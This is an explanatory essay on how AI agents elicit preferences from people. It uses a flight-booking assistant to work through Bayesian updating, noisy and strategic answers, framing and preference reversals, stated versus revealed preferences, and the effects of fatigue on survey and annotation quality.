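# Eliciting preferences from people who answer noisily, inconsistently or strategically

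## How an agent learns goals by asking, and how answers go wrong

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions or offering them choices. Economists, pollsters and designers of recommendation software have worked on it for decades. It matters for AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf) because an agent that misunderstands someone's goal will pursue the wrong one. An agent can ask people what they want, but they sometimes answer carelessly or when tired, are swayed by how a question is worded, or choose their answers to influence what the agent does next. An agent that takes every answer at face value will therefore learn some things that are false.

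Suppose a traveller asks a software agent to book a flight to London. Dong, Hu and colleagues point out in *Value of Information* (2026) that such a request leaves out the budget, the preferred departure time and the tolerance for layovers, and that even a cleverer agent could not fill these in without outside help. If one flight takes four hours and costs $450, and another takes nine hours and costs $150, the right choice depends on whether this traveller cares more about journey time or price, which the agent does not know.

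Agents of this kind are already on sale. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for their users. In December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

### One round of questioning

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the agent considers only two hypotheses about the traveller, "time matters most" and "price matters most". Before asking anything, it gives each a probability of 0.50. These starting probabilities are the prior.

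An agent's prior can treat some preferences as more likely than others. Most people like cheaper flights, and Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes language models without special training as often assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but it is wrong for a traveller who would gladly pay more to get home sooner, so the agent should ask.

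Each hypothesis is a claim about utility, a number for how much a person values an option. The agent cannot see utilities, so it has to infer them. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports flight-booking experiments in which a flight's utility is a weighted sum of its departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight is between −1 and 1, and someone with a weight of −1 on price strongly prefers low fares. For the two London flights, we need only the difference in utility. The short flight's utility is 2 higher than the cheap flight's if time matters most, and 2 lower if price matters most.

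The agent now asks which of the two flights the traveller would take, and the traveller picks the short one. What should the agent make of that? It needs an answer model, an assumption about how likely each answer is, given what the person wants. The usual choice for comparisons between two options is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of the two options, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the person guesses, picking each option with probability one half. As β grows, the chance of picking the better option approaches 1. Under this model, mistakes are more likely when the utilities are close. With β = 1, the person picks the better option with probability 0.88 when the gap is 2, but only 0.55 when the gap is 0.2.

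The course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* leave β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. This loses little, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the utility gap. For the same reason, we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is reliable with mild preferences or unreliable with strong ones.

The agent then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs based on the answer. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the chance of the observed answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

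| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of choosing the short flight | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time matters most | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Price matters most | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The last column shows the posterior, which is the agent's probabilities for what the person wants after taking the answer into account. One choice of the short flight has raised the probability of "time matters most" from 0.50 to 0.88. A second such choice would raise it to 0.98, while a choice of the cheap flight instead would return it to 0.50. These numbers depend on β. If the agent had assumed β = 0.5, the same first answer would have raised the probability only to 0.73; with β = 3, it would have risen to 0.998.

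The short flight's expected utility is now higher by 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2, or about 1.5, so the agent should book it if it has to book something. It could also ask another question. Dong and colleagues call this the choice between clarifying and committing, and they make it using the value of information, which is how much a question is expected to improve the final decision.

People often answer in sentences, and then the agent cannot list every possible answer or every possible goal. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), which the flight task is based on, collected messages that people wrote to a booking assistant. One message, "american is the flight that i want", settles a single booking but doesn't give the reason. In another, the writer rules out an airline and complains about price and stops, which is relevant to every later booking as well. The assistant in *Rational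 Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) considers only a few candidate goals, which a language model proposes and scores by how well each fits the conversation so far. These scores approximate the multiplication in the table.

The loop can work well when the answers are good. Qiu and colleagues ran an exact version of it for five rounds with 624 simulated travellers, each choosing among three flights by a fixed set of weights. The assistant picked the traveller's favourite out of three new flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

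The simulated travellers never made mistakes, so Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people, who rated how they felt about each feature and then chose a flight from each of five sets of three. Accuracy was substantially lower with them, and the researchers traced the drop to choices that did not match the ratings. It is unclear whether the choices or the ratings were wrong, since people can also misjudge how much price matters to them when they rate it on a scale.

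### Four kinds of bad answer

Sometimes the traveller wants the short flight and taps the cheap one by accident. Random slips like this do not all follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on teaching robots through comparisons, simulates two unreliable teachers. One answers by the Bradley–Terry formula and errs mostly when the options are close in value. The other gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, 10% or 15%, however easy the comparison is. An agent can estimate how often a person slips, but only if its model of the person's answers allows for slips.

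The exact assistant in the flight experiments made no allowance for mistaken answers. It gave zero probability to any set of weights that did not fit a choice, so one mistaken tap would eliminate the user's true weights, and no later answer could restore them. This may help explain why, with real people, language models trained to imitate the assistant did better than the assistant itself.

Occasional mistakes do limited damage to an agent that can tolerate them. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used the same flight task but replaced some of the traveller's five choices with random ones. They scored trained language models by how often the models agreed with an exact Bayesian assistant. Replacing one choice made no significant difference to the scores, but replacing three did.

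Low effort is another matter. By the twentieth question the traveller wants to be done and taps whichever flight is at the top of the screen. Survey researchers call this satisficing: giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of thinking the question through. Qiu and colleagues evidently expected some of it. They made participants think for at least 30 seconds before each choice, and they added reordered copies of the data so that no set of flights always stood at the end, where attention may flag. (These are precautions; they give no measure of how common the problem was.)

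The wording of a question can also change the answer. "Would you pay $300 more to save five hours?" and "Would you travel five hours longer to save $300?" describe the same two flights. The first draws attention to the extra money and the second to the extra hours, so a traveller without a firm view may well say no to both, choosing the cheap flight in the first case and the short flight in the second. A change in the answer that comes only from the presentation is called a framing effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, interface design and fatigue among the things that shift people's judgments when they compare the outputs of AI systems.

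Finally, someone may answer strategically, choosing an answer for its effect on what the agent will do rather than for its truth. Suppose two colleagues travel together, and the agent books whichever flight gives them the most utility in total. The first would gain 1 from taking the short flight, and the second would gain 2 from taking the cheap one. If both are truthful, the agent books the cheap flight. If the first claims that the short flight is worth 5, the agent books that one instead, and the first colleague benefits at the second's expense. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) analyse agents that serve several people with differing interests. They argue from impossibility theorems in voting theory that strategic answers may make it harder for the agent to learn what each person wants.

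### Why asking more helps with some faults only

The traveller described earlier prefers the short flight and picks it 88% of the time, so a single answer has a 12% chance of pointing the wrong way. If the agent asks three such questions and the slips are independent (one slip doesn't make another more likely), the chance that most of the answers are wrong falls to about 4%. With five questions, it falls to about 1.4%. The slips average out because they are random and fall on both sides of the truth.

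Suppose instead that the wording pushes this traveller towards the cheap flight, so that ten questions yield seven cheap choices and three short ones. The agent doesn't know about the push and updates as before, with β = 1. Its belief in "time matters most" drops from 0.50 to about 0.0003. Ten more questions with the same wording and the same split would lower it to roughly one in nine million, making the agent more certain of a false conclusion.

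Low-effort answers can add random noise or a consistent bias, depending on how the options are ordered. Suppose a tired traveller always taps the top flight. If the agent shuffles the list, the traveller is choosing at random, which mostly just wastes questions. But if the list puts the cheapest flight first, every tap looks like a preference for cheaper flights.

Asking more people does not remove an error that they share. The same textbook's example is verbosity bias, in which longer chatbot answers seem more helpful to the people judging them. This is a reason to be careful with single figures for noise. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites a concern from earlier work that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular collection of human choices between chatbot replies, are noise. If those errors are random, the main effect is that training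 needs more data, but if they favour longer replies, training will produce a wordy chatbot however much data is collected.

With steering, the error also depends on the rule the agent uses to interpret answers. Suppose the agent learns that the first colleague exaggerates fivefold and starts dividing their claims by five. The colleague can then claim 25 so that the agent still arrives at 5. The correction would work on a fixed bias, but here it gives the colleague a reason to exaggerate more.

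### The assistance game

To reason about this, the agent needs some account of why the person answers as they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model that researchers now call an assistance game. In it, a person and an agent share a goal, but at the start only the person knows it, and the agent has a prior over possible goals. They act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal. In the travel case, the assistant receives the same reward as the traveller, but only the traveller knows how much an hour is worth.

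Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a game always has a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current situation and the agent's belief. So the 0.88 from the first round and the flights on offer can replace the whole history of questions and answers. Their robot also had a setting much like β, which controlled how close to optimal it expected the person's behaviour to be, and it did best with a middling value. The robot learns nothing if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfect behaviour, it cannot distinguish between the many goals that would lead to the same actions.

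Because the reward is shared, the person in this game gains nothing by leading the agent to a wrong booking, though they may shape an answer to teach the agent faster. The game does not cover the two colleagues, because they do not share one goal. Even with a single person, the meaning of an answer depends on what that person would have said if they had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that the agent's update depends on the person's entire way of acting, not only on the action it observed. "I'd rather not fly for nine hours" is stronger evidence from someone who seldom complains than from someone who complains about every flight.

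Assistance games contribute a way to reason about the person's motives in answering. Preference elicitation, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, contributes methods for choosing the questions that reveal the most. Survey methodology contributes long experience of how wording, order, format and length change what people say. An agent that questions people needs all three, and common practice falls short. Conitzer and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which leading companies use to train chatbots on people's choices between outputs, assumes that those choices reflect a true reward, with some noise. That assumption fits random errors such as the stray tap, but not the systematic effects of a sorted screen or a loaded question, or the strategic answer of the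 colleague who says 5 and means 1.

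## Wording the question and choosing the form of the answer

To find out whether a traveller cares more about price or journey time, an agent has to decide how to describe the flights and what kind of answer to ask for, such as a sentence, a score or a choice. Both decisions can change what the traveller appears to want.

### The same options in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three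 chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain programme.

If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. The experiment can't show which students these were, because nobody answered both versions.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that wording affects choices because it can move the reference point from which people judge outcomes as gains or losses. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses. They also mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, which affects their choices even when nothing is uncertain. The credit-card industry once asked for the difference between cash and card prices to be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge", because customers resent a surcharge more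 than they regret a missed discount.

Wording also affects what people compare an amount with. In another of the problems, 68% of respondents would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so when the calculator cost $125. Similarly, a traveller might accept an extra hour of travel to save $30 on a $90 fare but not on a $900 fare. An agent estimating what an hour is worth to this traveller would get two different figures.

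Tversky and Kahneman describe such effects as large and systematic but by no means universal, and real money did not remove them.

### Choosing and pricing

The form of the answer can reverse a preference even when the description of the options stays the same. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average.

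The students first chose whether they would rather play the safe bet or the long shot in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers came from the same utilities, the bet a student chose should also have had the higher price. Yet 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Few students chose the long shot and then put the higher price on the safe bet, and 144 never did.

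Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether these inconsistencies could just be slips. They assumed that a share p of the answers came from a true preference for the safe bet, and that people misreported their preferences at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the answers, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25, so no combination of error rates works. This is a problem for the simple agent in the previous section, whose answer model also assumes that each option has one utility, however the agent asks.

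The researchers' explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and subtracting too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, also attribute most of the effect to people overpricing long shots, and argue that payoffs weigh more heavily in pricing than in choosing. If the same is true of flights, asking "How much would you pay to save five hours?" will give the fare more weight than asking people to choose between two flights.

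Economists were sceptical, and Grether and Plott ran the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics, but the reversals survived their changes to the method, as Collins and James (2015) note. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also reported reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

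Contradictions like these can cost people money. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student chose a safe bet over a long shot three times, yet finally priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer, and the same trades could be repeated. In the original study's real-money experiment, the researchers pressed 11 students about their reversals. Six changed some answers after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how they could lose money this way. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt.

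Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws on this view. One of the students described something similar when he said that a bet's worth to him changed when it "wasn't being compared with something". If a preference is constructed this way, there may be no earlier utility for the agent to uncover. The traveller who has never thought about what an hour is worth will work it out from whatever the question brings to mind.

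### Free text, ratings, choices and rankings

An agent can ask travellers to describe what they want in their own words, score each flight, choose between two flights, or rank several. In their own words, travellers can mention things the agent would never have asked about, such as a bad knee, but they leave a lot out. A score shows how much someone likes a flight, although two people who like it equally may give it a 5 and a 7. Choosing between two flights is easier than scoring them, but it doesn't show how much better the chosen flight is. Ranking four flights settles six pairs, but the traveller has to keep all four in mind.

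People can express different preferences depending on the form of the answer. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ordered gambles differently when rating them than when pricing them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared scores from 1 to 7 for individual chatbot answers with choices between pairs of the same answers. The scores and choices didn't match for 59% of 500 pairs.

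That figure overstates the conflict because it counts every pair where one method gave a tie and the other a winner as a mismatch. The two methods gave opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. If a tie against a winner counts as half a match, the two methods agree about 63% of the time. On the same scoring, one person's choices agreed with the consensus of three others 62.7% of the time. The scores and the choices also came from different people, so the study can't show how often a single person would contradict themselves by switching from scores to choices.

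The form of the answer affected which chatbot looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring program on ratings and another on choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained program raised the chatbot's win rate against a rival by 11.2 percentage points, and the ratings-trained program raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who tests with only one form could easily conclude that it is also the best form for training.

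### Describing what you want or showing it

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people describe, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two as ways of instructing an AI agent. It begins with a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover.

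In the experiment, 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. While they could still see those choices, they wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, the original 13 choices and gave another copy only the written instructions. Each copy then predicted the new choices. A participant's bonus could depend on either copy's picks, so vague instructions might cost them money.

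The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions was right 71% of the time. The gap is statistically clear but small, less than half a question out of 13. A copy that had no information about the person scored 65%, so the choices added nine points and the instructions six.

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the difficult pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistency. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, brought the score to only 68%. For the travel assistant, this suggests offering flights that force a trade-off, since almost everyone will take a flight that is both cheaper and faster.

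The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote the instructions itself, based on the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, which was not statistically different from the accuracy when using the choices directly. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' instructions.

Choices had their biggest advantage among people who broke a standard rule of consistency. Tversky and Kahneman found an example of this pattern. In their study, 78% of people preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but only 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. The second pair is the first with both chances cut to a quarter. Ellis and Huang found no significant gap between the two methods among people who never showed such patterns. Inconsistent people may have more to explain.

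Participants could not tell which method worked better for them. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When asked which copy should act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not distinguishable from chance. An agent therefore has little reason to base its method on whether the traveller prefers describing or choosing.

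The main results held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the two models differed when they were given both kinds of information and these conflicted. Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time, so the same traveller could get different bookings depending on which model the assistant runs on.

The comparison favours choices in one respect, because Ellis and Huang scored both copies against later choices of the same kind. Any quirk in how someone picks lotteries therefore counts as part of what they want, even if they would reject it on reflection.

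Chen and colleagues looked at stated preferences in a less tidy setting. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people scored the importance of seven qualities of chatbot answers, such as factual accuracy and safety, and then rated answers from 21 models. The stated priorities matched the ratings only by some measures. People who valued a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it. But on average they did not reliably favour answers that scored higher on a text measure of the quality. (Some of these measures were crude. The one for factual accuracy counted numbers and capitalised words.)

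Length was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings, but the survey had no question about it. The seven stated priorities were a poor guide to how much a person valued length. Plain requests were a better guide, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. So "Would you accept a layover to save $100?" is probably a better question for the traveller than "How important is comfort to you?"

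None of this helped much in predicting which answers an individual would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy, and adding concrete requests improved it by 0.13 percentage points. Weights learned from each person's past ratings didn't detectably help either, with a median of only six conversations per person. So revealed preferences are not automatically informative. Ellis and Huang designed their lotteries to tell people apart, while the PRISM participants rated whatever the chatbots produced.

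### Teaching people to answer the way the agent expects

An agent could encourage people to answer the way its model assumes, instead of fitting the model to how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The vehicle lost a point for each move, and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People compared short stretches of driving, and a program tried to work out the point values from their answers.

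The question "Which path do you prefer?" has at least two sensible readings. People may compare the points earned in each stretch of driving, called partial return, or how far each stretch fell short of the best available moves, called regret. For example, if one stretch picks up a coin but heads away from the destination, while the other heads straight for it, the first can earn more points and still be the worse piece of driving. If people answer in one sense and the program learning from their answers assumes the other, it may learn the wrong goal.

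The researchers tried three ways of closing this gap. Displaying the points or the regret beside each stretch moved answers towards the matching reading, in groups of about 40 people, but this method requires knowing the goal in advance. Training people to work out one of the two quantities also worked, in groups of ten, but only the training in adding up points carried over to a different game.

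Changing the question alone had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers significantly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not shift them significantly towards regret. Nine people answered each question. In a version of the game with an element of chance, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" shifted answers significantly towards regret, although the researchers had written it to encourage another reading. Still, in the original game, both reworded questions helped the program more often learn goals that led to near-optimal driving.

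Changing how a question is asked may create a preference rather than measure one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. This is a fair defence of their experiments, because they taught everyone the point values beforehand, so there was a right answer to recover. Better questions often helped to recover it.

For the same reason, we can't learn from the experiments how training would affect someone's own preferences. Nobody has given the traveller a table showing what an hour is worth. If the assistant trains them to judge each flight by its fare plus $40 for every hour in transit, they may express their old view more clearly, or they may simply adopt the assistant's. To find out, researchers could train some travellers and not others, then compare the flights they book months later without the assistant. If the groups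 booked differently, the training would have changed more than how travellers answer questions.

Until someone has done this, there is a stronger case for rewording a question to clarify its subject, as in "Thinking only of this trip", than to suggest how to value the options, as in "Which flight would a sensible person book?"

### When two fair wordings give opposite answers

Suppose a non-refundable ticket costs $300 and a refundable one costs $360. The assistant can present the difference as a surcharge ("Would you pay $60 extra to be able to get your money back?") or as a saving ("Would you give up refunds to save $60?"). Both descriptions are accurate. A traveller who dislikes surcharges more than they like discounts may say no to both questions, and so appear to prefer the non-refundable ticket under the first wording and the refundable one under the second.

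Suppose further questions also show that the traveller would pay up to $30 for refunds when the assistant talks about surcharges, but would want at least $100 to give them up when it talks about savings.

Averaging the two figures is the simplest response, but the result depends on the mix of questions. With one question of each wording, refunds are worth $65 and the assistant buys the refundable ticket. If it had used two surcharge wordings and one saving wording, the average would be about $53 and it would buy the other ticket. Averaging works for random errors, but here there may be no true value between $30 and $100. The Bayesian update in the previous section has a similar weakness, since opposite answers of equal strength cancel out.

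Another approach is to favour the better-informed answer, which is sometimes easy to identify. Tversky and Kahneman gave people two decisions about gambles side by side, and 73% picked a combination that was certain to be worse than one they had passed up. When other people saw the combinations already added together, they all avoided the worse one.

For the ticket, the assistant could point out that this traveller cancels about one trip in ten. The refundable ticket would then cost $324 on average, since the traveller would pay $360 nine times out of ten, and the non-refundable one would always cost $300. A traveller who goes by average cost should buy the non-refundable ticket.

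Somebody has to decide what counts as better informed. Average cost leaves out the peace of mind a refundable ticket gives, which may be what the traveller is paying for. The assistant cannot learn from choices alone whether dislike of a surcharge is a mistake or part of what the person wants. In the disease problem, both versions contain the same information. Tversky and Kahneman suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?", but they add that the wording can also affect how people feel about the outcome.

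The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009, which ranks A above B only if the person chooses A under every wording. The table compares the three approaches at different prices for refunds. The "told the odds" column assumes a traveller who cancels one trip in ten and chooses whichever option costs less on average.

| Extra cost of refunds | Surcharge wording | Saving wording | Average | Told the odds | Every wording |
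|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Refundable | Refundable | Refundable | Refundable | Refundable |
| $60 | Non-refundable | Refundable | Refundable | Non-refundable | No ranking |
| $120 | Non-refundable | Non-refundable | Non-refundable | Non-refundable | Non-refundable |

Bernheim and Rangel's rule stops the assistant from presenting an effect of its own wording as the traveller's preference. But the rule gives no ranking between $30 and $100, where the traveller most needs help. Adding wordings can widen this range but never narrow it, because a single loaded question is enough to block a ranking, so the assistant still has to judge which wordings are fair.

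Slips also make the rule unreliable if the assistant applies it to single answers. Suppose a traveller is unaffected by wording but picks the better option only 88% of the time. The answers to two questions will conflict 21% of the time, and the answers to five will not all agree 47% of the time. The assistant would need to repeat each wording, or estimate the slip rate, before concluding that the wording made the difference.

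This rule seems the best of the three to start with, because asking in more than one way also helps to check whether a stable preference exists. If the rule gives no ranking, the assistant can show the traveller both descriptions together and ask again. It should not push for an answer, since some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students changed their answers only under pressure, and such answers may reflect the questioner's influence more than the person's preference. If the traveller can't decide and the booking can't be delayed, the assistant could choose the ticket that is easier to undo, which here means paying $60 for refunds the traveller may not want.

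## Fatigue and effort over a session

Asking about each trade-off in several wordings, and repeating each wording to rule out slips, takes many questions. With four trade-offs, two wordings of each, and each wording asked three times, the traveller would face 24 questions before the assistant booked anything, and might answer the last ones much less carefully than the first.

Survey researchers often explain declining effort over a session with psychologist Jon Krosnick's 1991 account of satisficing. To answer a question well, a person has to work out what it means, search memory, form a judgment, and match that judgment to the options. People who satisfice either do all four steps less thoroughly or skip the searching and judging and pick whatever looks reasonable. Krosnick argued that satisficing is more likely when the task is harder, and less likely when the person is more able and motivated.

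The assistant can expect more trouble when flights differ in fare, duration, stops and baggage rules than when they differ only in fare and duration. Wanting a good booking gives the traveller a reason to answer honestly, but it may not be enough to make them study a twentieth pair of flights.

Each of the common shortcuts leaves a trace in the answers, though each trace also has an innocent explanation.

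| Shortcut | Trace | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Flights at the top of the list win unusually often | The list puts the best flights first |
| Agreeing with any statement | Yes to "I'd pay more to save time" and also to "I'd travel longer to save money" | Both are true, at different prices |
| Giving the same rating down a list | Long runs of identical answers | The flights are about equally good |
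| Saying "don't know" | More of these answers late in the session | The later questions are harder, or the person has no view |

Shortcuts can also create patterns in the answers that don't reflect anyone's opinions. *Satisficing*, a methodological report for the US General Social Survey, warns that shortcuts can dramatically distort what correlations between answers seem to show. For example, if some travellers agree with every statement, people who say they like window seats will appear more likely to like early departures.

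### What changes late in a session

Researchers can separate fatigue from other explanations by asking the same question early for some people and late for others. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) did this in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, with household interviews in rural Liberia and Malawi that took about two and a half hours. They shuffled three blocks of questions, which moved a given question by up to about half an hour. From these shifts, they estimated that an extra hour of interviewing led people to list 26–64% fewer items from memory, such as money they had given to others. When the interviewer went through a fixed list, such as 35 foods, the extra hour made people 10–19% more likely to report nothing for a given item. It also reduced reported spending on food by 25%.

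That last figure is so large partly because a skipped item counted as zero, so families appeared to have spent less on food when they had only reported less of it. An assistant would make the same mistake if it assumed that a traveller who didn't mention layovers didn't care about them.

It is less clear whether people were tired or had learned that saying "no" brings fewer follow-up questions. Jeong and colleagues also shuffled the questions in 30–40 minute phone surveys of people who had already been through several rounds. Anyone who had learned to say "no" should have done so from the start of the call, but people still reported less as the call went on, which suggests tiredness. However, people also left out things that are easy to remember, so some may have been shortening the interview on purpose.

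*Are we done yet?* reports that when respondents in rural Ghana described the work of each member of their household, moving someone one place down the list cut the number of activities reported for that person by 2.2%. Accuracy can also suffer. *I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!*, from the Bank of Canada, finds that scores on financial literacy questions were 5–15% lower when the questions came at the end of a survey.

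Some experiments find little or no effect. Jeong and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Kenyan farmers in which shuffling the sections made no difference. *Surely Shorter is Better?* compared questionnaires of about 50 and 35 minutes in Austria, and the shorter one raised the response rate only slightly.

Repeated choices between two options provide the most reassuring evidence for the travel assistant. In 2015, political scientists asked 4,921 online survey-takers to choose between 30 pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. A candidate's party changed the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first pair, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. If people had started clicking at random, this effect would have shrunk towards zero. These respondents were practised and paid, and candidates are a familiar subject, but 20 quick choices between flights are still probably less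 of a strain than an hour of recalling and listing.

### Labelling for weeks

People who label data for AI training may work at it for weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Over the same period, the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students.

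We would expect people who repeat a label without thinking to produce longer runs, but the evidence here is weak. Given the final mix of labels, even a perfectly careful annotator who saw the tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6. That average would be higher if the later batches happened to contain more of one label.

The study also can't show that fatigue caused the disagreement. Three annotators are too few to generalise from, everyone did the batches in the same order, and the later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and the end of the semester. As the students got busier, they also labelled the same tweet further apart in time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels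 and standards. The near-perfect agreement might also mean that the students sometimes worked side by side, although they were meant to label alone.

A difficult job might change what people prefer as well as how carefully they answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people who compare chatbot replies under prolonged strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from people in this state, and that this state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall share of comparisons won by the comforting reply then rises by 3 percentage points, however many comparisons a company collects.

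This is a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on real raters, and most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They offer five predictions and a plan for an audit. The most direct prediction is that raters favour comforting replies more as they see more distressing material, but testing it requires companies' private records. The audit would give chatbots 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure whether the comforting style is concentrated in replies to the distressing ones. Even if it is, companies may have trained their chatbots to respond that way on purpose.

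### Planning a session

Shortening a session can reduce fatigue, but it loses whatever the dropped questions would have revealed. Asking less often can also help. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023), an analysis of star ratings for remote meetings, reports that as the survey went on, 4- and 5-star answers became more common and responses became rarer. The researchers suspected fatigue and recommended a cool-down period between requests. An assistant that asks for a rating after every trip could easily mistake a similar rise in high ratings for growing satisfaction.

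A break gives people a chance to recover, but some won't come back, and fares may change in the meantime. The Setswana study also suggests that people may apply different standards on different days.

Shuffling the options stops people from choosing the top one just because it comes first. In the surveys behind *On Design of Problem Token Questions in Quality of Experience Surveys* (2018), people ticked the problems they had noticed during an audio or video call. When the order was shuffled, they chose the item at the top of the usual list over 20% less often. Shuffling also slightly lowered the overall response rate for video surveys, by a relative 1.6%.

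Shuffling the questions spreads the effects of low effort roughly evenly across them but does not make anyone pay more attention, according to *The Quantitative Reasoning for College Science (QuaRCS) Assessment, 1* (2015), which describes a numeracy test for students. Shuffling is still worthwhile for the assistant, because random errors are easier to average out than a consistent bias. The assistant should also vary which flight appears on the left, in case the traveller always clicks the same side.

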